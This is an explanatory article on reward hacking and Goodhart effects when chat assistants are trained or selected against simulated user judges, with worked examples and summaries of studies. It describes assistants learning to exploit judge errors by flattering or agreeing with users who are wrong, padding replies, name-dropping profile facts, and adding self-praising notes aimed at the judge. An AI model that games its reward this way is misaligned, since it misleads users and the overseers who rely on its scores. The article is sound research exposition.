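# Goodhart effects when assistants are optimized against a simulated user judge

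## What is a simulated user judge, and how is an assistant optimized against one?

A simulated user judge is a language model that scores an assistant's replies as one particular user would. It takes a reply and information about the user, such as a profile or past conversations, and outputs a number, or it takes several replies and chooses between them. Developers use these judges to improve chat assistants, either by training the assistant to earn higher scores or by generating several replies and showing the user only the top-scoring one. In both cases, the judge's output is a proxy for the user's real satisfaction. If developers optimize for it strongly enough, the score can keep rising while real satisfaction stays flat or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

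Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Most people know the law from a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. Machine learning researchers call the sharp form of the problem reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a rise in the reward that a policy trains on while the true objective falls. The policy is the assistant model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to replies. In that paper's experiments a program could compute the true reward exactly, but no such program exists for a person's satisfaction.

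Dorota, an invented user, is a night-shift nurse who likes short answers and hates lectures. Her manager has sent her a written warning for leaving before the handover ended, and she wants an assistant to help her reply. In this example, she did leave early, and a letter that admits this and explains why has the best chance of getting the warning removed from her file.

It is easy to confuse the judge's score for a draft letter with Dorota's own satisfaction or with how well the draft serves her. Her satisfaction is what she would say about the draft if asked. How well it serves her depends on what happens to the warning, not on anyone's rating. A draft that blames the manager for everything might score 9 out of 10 and delight Dorota, yet leave the warning in place. A second draft might also score 9 but irritate her because it keeps mentioning that she is a nurse. A more accurate judge would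 give the second draft a lower score but not the first, since even a perfect imitation of Dorota would rate the first as highly as she does.

### From a profile to a score

A simulated user stands in for Dorota because training needs far more ratings than she is likely to give. She might rate a dozen letters before she lost patience. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), each training step used four conversations with each of 32 simulated users, and a run lasted 100 steps, for a total of 12,800 scored conversations to train one fairly small model.

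Feedback from real users is also poor training material. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people rarely give explicit ratings and that their reactions can be ambiguous or inconsistent from turn to turn. Privacy and consent make personal conversations hard to collect and release. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulation is cheap and spares people from talking to an undertrained model.

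Developers use persona conditioning to make a general-purpose language model stand in for one user. They put the user's profile, history or stated preferences into the model's input so that it answers as that user. Ma and colleagues write a persona as a list of features with values, covering basic facts about the user, conversational habits, and constraints on the output. They hide some features at random, because in practice nobody has a complete description of a user, and a language model turns the rest into a written instruction. For Dorota, the list might contain "occupation: nurse", "length: short" and "tone: no lecturing", and the instruction would tell the model to behave as a nurse who wants short answers and dislikes lectures.

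A training system can infer satisfaction from the simulated user's behavior instead of a rating. Ma and colleagues train a model to rewrite users' prompts, and their system counts a follow-up request from the simulated user as dissatisfaction and the end of the conversation as satisfaction. However, a real user might also stop typing because they had given up.

### Using the score: best-of-n selection and GRPO

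Best-of-n selection is the simpler way to optimize against a judge. The assistant generates n replies to the same request, the judge scores each one, and the system keeps the reply with the highest score. If the assistant writes four letters for Dorota and the judge scores them 6, 7, 7 and 8, she sees the one that scored 8. The assistant does not change, so the procedure runs again for her next request. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the score and makes it more likely that the winning letter was chosen because of an error by the judge.

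Reinforcement learning changes the assistant. Many of the systems discussed here use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which starts in the same way: the assistant produces a group of replies to one request and the judge scores them all. GRPO then keeps every reply and asks how each one did relative to its group:

advantage of a reply = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

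The scores for Dorota's four letters have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the letters' advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the last letter more likely and the first less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move these probabilities. Most versions also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. The cycle repeats over many users and requests, and eventually the assistant writes high-scoring letters on its first attempt, without a judge.

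Zhang and colleagues divide by a fixed constant instead of the standard deviation, so a given difference in reward always produces a step of the same size. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses no group and compares each reply's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

Subtracting the mean cancels any error the judge makes equally on every letter. If it gives every letter two points too many, the advantages stay the same, and best-of-n selection still picks the same winner. General leniency is therefore harmless, but leniency toward one kind of letter changes the order within the group, and the assistant learns from that order.

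The same arithmetic works for scoring whole conversations, provided that the comparison is fair. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same simulated user for every conversation in a group, with the same persona, problem, and degree of trust and openness. Otherwise a conversation could score higher just because it had an easier user. They also freeze the simulator during training. If it changed along with the assistant, a rising score could mean either that the assistant had improved or that the simulated users had become easier to please.

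### Who scores what

Developers arrange these parts in different ways, and an error can enter at different points in each.

In the simplest setup, the judge scores a single reply. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that takes a question, a user profile and a reply. The judge writes a critique with suggestions, then scores the reply from −5 to +5 on helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. The reward is a weighted sum of the three scores. Dorota's letter might lose points for naturalness because it sounds like a form. The assistant revises the letter using the critique, and PPO training uses both the original and revised letters.

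The judge was trained on about 22,000 examples whose critiques and scores came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, not from the users in the profiles. Zhu and colleagues had three human experts check the model that evaluated the finished assistants. Its agreement with them was decent (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), though the experts were also guessing what someone else would want.

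In a second arrangement, used by Suh and colleagues, a user simulator writes the user's side of the conversation and separate judges score the result. Their simulator receives the user's underlying goal and, in one version, a single line of persona, such as an instruction to be impatient. It exchanges up to five rounds of messages with the assistant. Two other language models then each give the transcript a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward for GRPO.

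The judges receive the user's goal, which the assistant has to work out, but only the simulator receives the persona. So the simulated Dorota would complain that a reply was too long, while the judges would have her goal of answering a warning but only as much evidence of her dislike of lectures as the transcript contained. They grade the assistant on her behalf but don't play her role. Both the simulator and the judges can introduce errors. An unrealistic simulator gives the assistant practice on conversations that real people would never have, and a biased judge rewards the wrong things in those conversations.

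Suh and colleagues kept the judges fixed and varied only the simulator, then tested some of the resulting assistants with 283 human participants. For their automated benchmark, they used three held-out judges, meaning judges not used in training, because an assistant can adapt to the quirks of the judge used to train it.

### RLVER: the simulated user's mood as the reward

In the remaining arrangement, the same simulated user writes the messages and scores the assistant. The best-known example is Tencent's RLVER (Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards), which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for emotional support.

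In RLVER, a language model invents each user from three sentences of everyday talk and some personality traits. It first writes a portrait with a name, age, occupation, hobbies and manner of speaking. It then writes a backstory around a topic and an intention, which is hidden from the assistant. The backstory includes a forecast of which replies will raise or lower the character's mood.

During the conversation, the simulator works through a fixed series of questions after every reply: what the reply expresses, whether it fits the hidden intention, and how the character feels about it. The answer ends in a change of mood between −10 and +10, which goes onto a running emotion score between 0 and 100. The updated mood then shapes the character's next message. When the conversation stops, the reward is

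r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score after the last turn T. If a simulated Dorota began at 50 and three replies moved her by +8, −3 and +10, she would end at 65 and the assistant would earn 0.65. Nothing in the formula refers to her letter or to the warning.

On the paper's main test, the Sentient Benchmark, PPO training raised the model's score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark consists of 100 new scenarios with the same kind of simulated user. By default, DeepSeek-V3 plays the user in both training and testing, so the gain is measured by the same judge the model was optimized against.

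Wang and colleagues also argue that RLVER avoids the usual reward hacking because its scores are deterministic and open to inspection, whereas an ordinary learned reward model gives an unexplained number. But the scores are "verifiable" in a weaker sense than answers in mathematics, which a program can check against the correct ones. A reader can verify that an RLVER score followed from some written reasoning, though the reasoning is still a language model's guess about how an imaginary person feels.

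The paper also reports that the trained models did not raise their scores by writing longer and longer replies. This is useful evidence against one familiar shortcut, but little evidence about others, such as praise. Praise and what the paper classifies as deep empathy both became much more frequent during training, which the paper interprets as a sign of genuine empathy. A simulator that rewards praise too highly would produce the same increase. The paper's appendix gives some reason for worry, since it describes the standard simulated user as receptive enough to respond well to general encouragement that misses the user's goal.

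Tests with real users could have settled some of this, but the 2025 paper reports none, and the abstract of the conference version of *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) doesn't mention any. The 2025 paper does cite earlier evidence that the emotion score correlates with established psychological measures of empathy and relationship quality. That evidence comes from the evaluation framework on which RLVER builds, so it predates training on the score. Under Goodhart's law, such a correlation can weaken once a model is trained to raise the score.

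The last part of the claim is that a wide range of simulated users protects against hacking, because no single taste dominates. The mix of users matters a good deal. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the user secretly wants to hear that they are not at fault, and in another 57 they want sincere praise for what they did. Together these scenarios make up 24.6% of the pool, the share of validation-seeking users that Zhang and colleagues report.

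They retrained the same Qwen model in RLVER's environment with that share set at values from 0 to 50%, and tested each version on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides who was in the wrong. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training made the assistant 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to tell people at fault that they had done nothing wrong. With no validation-seekers, that rate stayed at its starting level of about 34%. The assistant could not tell which users wanted validation, so it became more willing to endorse everyone.

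Dorota, who did leave early, is therefore somewhat more likely to hear that the warning is baseless. This can happen even if the simulator makes no mistakes, since many real people who want validation are presumably happy to get it. Zhang and colleagues trained only on simulated users and state that the effect has not been tested with real ones.

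## Why can choosing replies by the judge's score make them worse for the user?

A letter can get the top score from Dorota's judge because it is the best letter or because the judge overrated it. Picking the highest of many scores favors both kinds, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to overestimate the item's value.

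Sometimes Dorota gets a better letter than she would have without the judge, but the curse makes the improvement smaller than the score indicates. The curse can also reverse the gain, so that drawing more drafts gives her a worse letter. Two small calculations show when each happens. Both give each letter a "true value", which could stand for Dorota's satisfaction or for the letter's effect on her warning, since the arithmetic is the same. An ordinary letter has a true value of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

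### Random errors shrink the gain

Suppose the judge's score S is the letter's true value V plus an error E, where V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The highest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.34 on average. The score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so best-of-64 selection raises it by an average of 1.41 × 2.34, or about 3.3. V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winning letter therefore has an expected true value of about 1.7.

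Half of the apparent gain was error, but Dorota still gets a much better letter than a single draft would have given her. With 256 drafts she would do better still, at about 2.0. For normal errors of any size,

share of the score gain that is real = Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(E))

If the error had a variance of 4, best-of-64 selection would raise the score by 5.2 but the true value by only 1.0. However large the error variance, part of the gain in score is still a gain in true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and point out that if judges made only this kind of error, true value would always rise with the score. In their experiments true value eventually fell, so their judges must have made errors of another kind.

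### A blind spot reverses it

Now suppose the judge makes only one kind of mistake. One letter in 100 keeps mentioning that Dorota is a nurse. The judge always ranks such a letter first, perhaps because it matches her profile so well, but Dorota values it at −1. The true values of all other letters follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge ranks those letters correctly.

With probability 0.99^n, none of the n drafts is a nurse letter. The judge then picks the draft that really is best, which is worth m_n on average, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. In every other case the judge picks a nurse letter and Dorota gets −1. So

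expected true value = 0.99^n × m_n − (1 − 0.99^n)

| Drafts (n) | Chance of at least one nurse letter | True value with the blind spot | True value with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.76 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.71 | 2.00 |

The blind-spot curve rises and then falls because the expected gain from one more draft shrinks as n grows, while the expected loss increases. If no nurse letter has appeared yet, the next draft has a 99% chance of being an ordinary letter, which raises the expected maximum slightly, and a 1% chance of being a nurse letter, in which case Dorota loses the current best letter and gets −1 instead. At n = 4, the expected gain is 0.13 and the expected loss is 0.02. At n = 16, both are about 0.028, so the curve peaks there. At n = 64, the gain is only 0.006, because the best letter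 so far is hard to beat, and the loss is 0.033, because Dorota would lose a better letter.

The judge with the blind spot would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test, but it is the worse choice for anyone planning to draw 64 drafts. It picks the better of two randomly chosen letters about 98% of the time, compared with only 75% for the judge with random errors.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula that covers both cases. Sort all the letters the assistant might write by the judge's score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of the letters at position u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Then

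expected true value of best-of-n = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

The factor n·u^(n−1) is the probability density of the winner's position, and it concentrates near the top as n grows. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse only if Q decreases somewhere. If the errors are random and normal, Q keeps rising to the top, so a draft with a higher score is always better on average. With the blind spot, Q rises up to the 99th percentile and then drops to −1.

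Normal errors are safe in this sense only if they are independent of quality. If the judge is most erratic about bad letters, the most extreme scores come mainly from bad letters, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In a simulation of this kind, Gui and colleagues found a downturn even with a judge whose ranking accuracy was 83%. Heavy-tailed errors, which include far more extreme values than normal errors do, can also eliminate the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. But according to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct replies dominate the very top of the scores.

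Small tests therefore can't rule out a reversal. A defect in the top 1% of scores has little effect until the number of drafts, n, gets near 100, and one in the top 0.01% has little effect until n gets near 10,000. A developer who tested the blind-spot judge with up to 16 drafts would have seen a curve that only went up.

### Measuring how far selection moves the assistant

Researchers usually plot true value against KL divergence instead of n, because reinforcement learning has no n. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized assistant's replies, of the logarithm of each reply's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-n selection, the standard formula with natural logarithms is

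KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.64 for 4 drafts, 3.2 for 64 and 4.5 for 256. It grows slowly, so reaching 10 takes about 60,000 drafts and reaching 20 would take more than a billion.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the assistant would rarely write the same reply twice in n tries, as with letters of several sentences. It can be far too high when there are few possible replies. If an assistant answers only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

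### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

By 2022 many people had seen overoptimization happen, but nobody had measured it carefully, because that would have taken too many human ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model, a language model trained on people's choices between replies to output a score, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized an assistant against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

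The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β), so any positive β leads to a reversal if optimization goes on long enough. Gao and colleagues connect random error with α and attribute most of β to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. The two worked cases above show the same difference, since random errors only make the climb less steep, while the blind spot bends the curve down.

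Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. A larger assistant gained less from optimization because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller assistant's.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the formula describes averages, and single questions can behave quite differently. For one prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the reply with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The top reply out of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top reply out of 30,000 was a pothole,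 with a gold score of 0.55.

These curves are dated, since all the models involved belonged to the GPT-3 generation. They also show only the gap between a proxy and a larger model of the same family. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. For a simulated user judge, that would be the gap between the best available model of Dorota and Dorota herself.

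### What later work has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train an assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. So leaving out the explicit judge doesn't remove the problem.

More recent studies have used tasks with checkable answers instead of a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and a reward model choose among the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These results are the clearest evidence here that reversals aren't a by-product of using a model to stand in for the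 truth.

Choosing replies by the judge's score does not always make them worse. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 replies per prompt. The replies in the top eighth of the scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. One model's choices were best with two replies and got worse with more. Three other models did harm even when choosing between two. However, 32 replies are too few to reveal a defect in the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues also tried four reward models on mathematics problems, including GSM8K, with 256 answers per problem, and found no statistically supported decline when the models saw the question and answer in the usual format. The reward models that Yu and colleagues plotted did decline on GSM8K, so the effect seems to depend a good deal on the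 particular judge.

Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger theoretical claim, but it seems too strong as stated. They say that under best-of-n, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so a developer who had found the peak could stop looking. But if Dorota's judge ranked a rare and superb kind of letter, one in a million, above even the nurse letters, the true value would rise, fall as the judge chose nurse letters more often, and rise again with millions of drafts. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker claim that the best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than Q does.

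Two other possible fixes, measuring success differently and using judges that reason before they score, don't look promising. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking even when success is measured by how often the selected reply beats an ordinary one instead of by its average value. Many simulated user judges reason before they score, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that more reasoning ability does not necessarily make a judge more robust to overoptimization.

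### Why reinforcement learning can go further

Best-of-n picks from n replies that the original assistant writes, so it can make any given reply at most n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the assistant that the previous update produced.

Suppose that each letter has six sentences and that each sentence the original assistant writes has a 1 in 20 chance of mentioning nursing, independently of the others. A letter that mentions it in all six sentences then turns up about once in 64 million (20^6) drafts. Even if the judge gives that letter the highest possible score, best-of-64 selection will show it to Dorota at most about once in a million requests. If the assistant didn't change during training, a run of 12,800 conversations, the number Zhang and colleagues used, would almost certainly never include such a letter.

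But suppose each mention of nursing adds a little to the score. About a quarter of the first letters contain at least one mention, so roughly seven in ten groups of four include at least one such letter for GRPO to reward. The updates make mentions more common, so letters with two mentions appear more often and can outscore letters with one, and so on. Once half of all sentences mention nursing, one letter in 64 mentions it in every sentence, and training can reward that letter directly. Dorota may not have minded the first mention, since it showed that the letter was about her, so the early updates could have looked like progress to her while also raising the judge's score.

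Gao and colleagues measured this difference. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A larger KL divergence doesn't mean more damage, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. At equal proxy scores the two methods behaved similarly, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before the decline. The danger of reinforcement learning is that training can easily continue far past the peak, while best-of-n soon needs too much computation to continue.

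### Why a judge of one person may be worse

All of these experiments used judges that scored general quality or correctness. A judge that represents one person usually has much less data to learn from. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even ordinary reward models, which may learn from many people's choices, have to generalize from limited and possibly biased observations.

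In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but 8,000 different comparisons did. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest true gain a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. (The logarithm itself fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.) Their theory combines this with the optimization budget K, the KL divergence that a developer allows:

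achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

While K is less than log M, more optimization still helps. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons have no more information to exploit, and further optimization risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so in this model the number of drafts worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons, and Dorota might provide a dozen of those.

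A dozen is far outside the range of these experiments, and the comparison is a little unfair to simulated user judges. They start from a general-purpose language model that already captures a lot about what people want from a letter, so Dorota's profile only has to describe how she differs from other people. The judge may well be good at spotting a rude or rambling letter. It is more likely to be wrong about what is particular to her, where it has little evidence and has to guess from facts such as her job. A second judge with the same profile might easily make the same guess.

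Larger errors have different effects in the two worked cases. With more random error, extra drafts help Dorota less, but she can still only gain from them. With a larger blind spot, the expected true value starts to fall after fewer drafts. If nurse letters made up 5% of drafts instead of 1%, the best number of drafts would fall from about 16 to 5, and the expected true value at that number would fall from 1.36 to 0.67.

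## Which errors of the judge do assistants learn to exploit?

Real judges make errors much like those of the invented judge that always put nurse letters first. Studies have repeatedly found that judges give too much credit for agreement, for length and polish, for mentions of the user's profile, and for self-praise in the reply. An assistant can also exploit a simulator whose moves it can predict, or manipulate the users most susceptible to manipulation, but these four exploits require only a judge that overvalues something in the reply. Most of the evidence comes from judges that rate general quality, so it doesn't settle whether a judge playing one user would make the same errors.

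### Agreement

Suppose Dorota tells the assistant that the warning she received is unfair. A judge that rewards supportive replies will score agreement highly, but Dorota needs to hear that her letter should admit she left early. Researchers call a reply sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters a user who needed correction or disagreement.

Language models seem to overestimate how much people like flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated 100 questions that express an opinion and had GPT-4o write two answers to each, which differed mainly in how much they flattered the person asking. Three large models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, but human raters chose it only about half the time.

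However, those raters were reading replies that flattered someone else. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between replies, including Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own messages. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply slightly more often. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right.

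In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. Dorota's complaint about her manager roughly fits this description, so a judge that rewards agreement may be imitating her well rather than misjudging what she likes.

### How a rubric for kindness comes to reward agreement

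In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric (a written description of what the judge should score) that asks for supportive or courteous replies is enough to make an assistant more sycophantic. Developers rarely tell a judge to reward agreement and are more likely to give it a rubric like this one.

The researchers started from 3,602 values that others had observed in real conversations with AI. A language model rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy. The model then tested the 200 highest-rated values in 20 scenarios, each with two replies, one more sycophantic than the other. For each value, it predicted which reply a judge devoted to that value would prefer. From the 50 values with the strongest results, the researchers picked 20 distinct ones, including empathy, courtesy, supportiveness and social harmony.

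Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favors replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Each value also had a suppressed rubric that prioritized the opposite value. For supportiveness, the emphasized rubric penalizes replies that challenge the user's position, while the suppressed one rewards challenging it when warranted.

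Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately on each of the 40 rubrics and on a neutral one. In each 1,000-step run, the assistant wrote eight replies per prompt, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested the assistants on about 3,300 new messages designed to elicit agreement with a questionable claim. A separate grader, which was not given the training rubrics, decided whether each reply agreed inappropriately. This grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 checked examples.

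The emphasized rubrics produced more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones, and the gap grew throughout training:

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end, all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, with the largest gap, 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The averages were 39.88% for emphasized rubrics, 36.93% for suppressed ones, and 37.89% for the neutral judge. Emphasizing a value added only about two points to an already high rate, though the gap had not leveled off when training stopped.

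The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can have this effect, but not how often it does. The researchers chose 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some gaps were positive and others negative. Emphasizing clinical precision or realistic expectations, for example, made inappropriate agreement less common. Both experiments also used only one small model and one training algorithm.

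These results also have limited bearing on simulated user judges, because the judge saw only the message, the reply and the rubric, and was given no persona. But one of the randomly chosen values, context-awareness, is close to what developers ask of a simulated user judge. Its rubric rewards fitting the tone and content to the user's evident worldview, and its gap was positive.

### What a profile adds

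A third experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues used personas, but to test assistants rather than judges. They gave 14 existing assistants the same kind of tempting messages, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed author. Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

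Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect did not come simply from adding profile-like text. The profile added less, 3.87 points, when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the message. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found an effect in the same direction with posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. When users were clearly in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed them 67.5% of the time without a profile, and a profile increased that risk by 19.5%.

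A judge with Dorota's profile would plausibly also score agreement more generously, though neither study tested this. The judge is the same kind of model reading the same kind of paragraph, and its instructions tell it to see things from her side. But scoring a reply is a different task from writing one, and a profile that includes a preference for blunt advice could have the opposite effect.

### Length and polish

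Dorota asked for short answers, but many judges prefer long ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested judges, including four reward models trained on large collections of preference data, on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness. The judges preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People tended to like the lists too, but they were much less keen on jargon and vagueness. In more than half of the pairs testing those two features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority.

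The training data suggests that a judge learns such a preference much as in the length example of Gao and colleagues. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, so a reward model can learn to reward jargon itself. Across the study's five features, which include flattery, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the test pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices.

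Penalizing length can leave the underlying problem in place. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a version of its assistant gave answers that were 42% shorter but no more appropriate. The paper traces the problem to a reward that adds up points for separate criteria, rather than to length itself. Under such a reward, a short answer can still gain points by listing everything that might earn them.

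Judges that see a user profile can have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues compared their critique-writing judge with an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a score. The assistant trained against the reward model wrote replies averaging 995 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 409 for the one trained against the critique-writing judge. After a correction for length, the longer replies beat GPT-4o's in 51.8% of comparisons, and the shorter ones did so in 59.5%.

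An accuracy test on fixed examples did little to predict how different the assistants trained with the two judges would be. The 14-billion-parameter versions of the judges picked the better reply 78.7% and 80.6% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the critiques, since a judge that has to explain its score is harder to satisfy with superficial cues. But their judge's instructions also recommend replies of 300 to 400 tokens and tell it to deduct points for overlong answers to simple questions. The assistant's replies average 409 tokens, just above that range. Part of the improvement may therefore come from rules against exploits the researchers already knew about, and such rules would do less to stop new exploits.

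### Mentions of the persona

Under the same instructions, the judge is supposed to deduct points when a reply calls users by their full name, lists facts about them or uses forced metaphors based on their lives. In one of the paper's examples, a robotics manager asks for hotel restaurants with healthy light meals near an exhibition in Shanghai. The assistant addresses her by name, mentions the car she drives and compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors she studies.

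A judge of personalization rewards signs that a reply was written for a particular user, and the easiest sign to produce is a fact from the user's profile. Zhu and colleagues found that the assistant trained against the single-score judge raised its score by explicitly mentioning the user's traits.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), several open-weight judges gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned the user's details, while human ratings differed by only 0.03. GPT-5.4's scores differed about as little as the humans' did. One Claude model made the opposite error and rated such replies 0.39 lower. An assistant trained against that judge might learn to avoid mentioning a user's job even in a letter about a missed handover, where it is relevant.

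Judge models that mentioned personal details more often in their own replies also tended to reward such mentions more (rank correlation 0.90). This gives some support to the inference about profiles and agreement, because a model that agrees more when it has a profile may also reward agreement more. But the correlation concerns a different habit, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), which for such a strong correlation implies that very few models were tested.

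*APM* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b rate personalization with no profile, with a random profile, and with a more detailed persona. Even with a persona, the judge could reward replies that looked personalized but did not adapt to the user.

Optimization can start from a habit that some assistants already have. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants with a memory of past conversations often overuse what they remember, which can make replies feel forced or intrusive.

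### Text written for the judge

The reply about restaurants ends with a note that it fully takes into account the user's professional background and dietary preferences. This note doesn't help the user choose a restaurant, but a judge looking for personalization may accept it as evidence that the reply meets the criteria.

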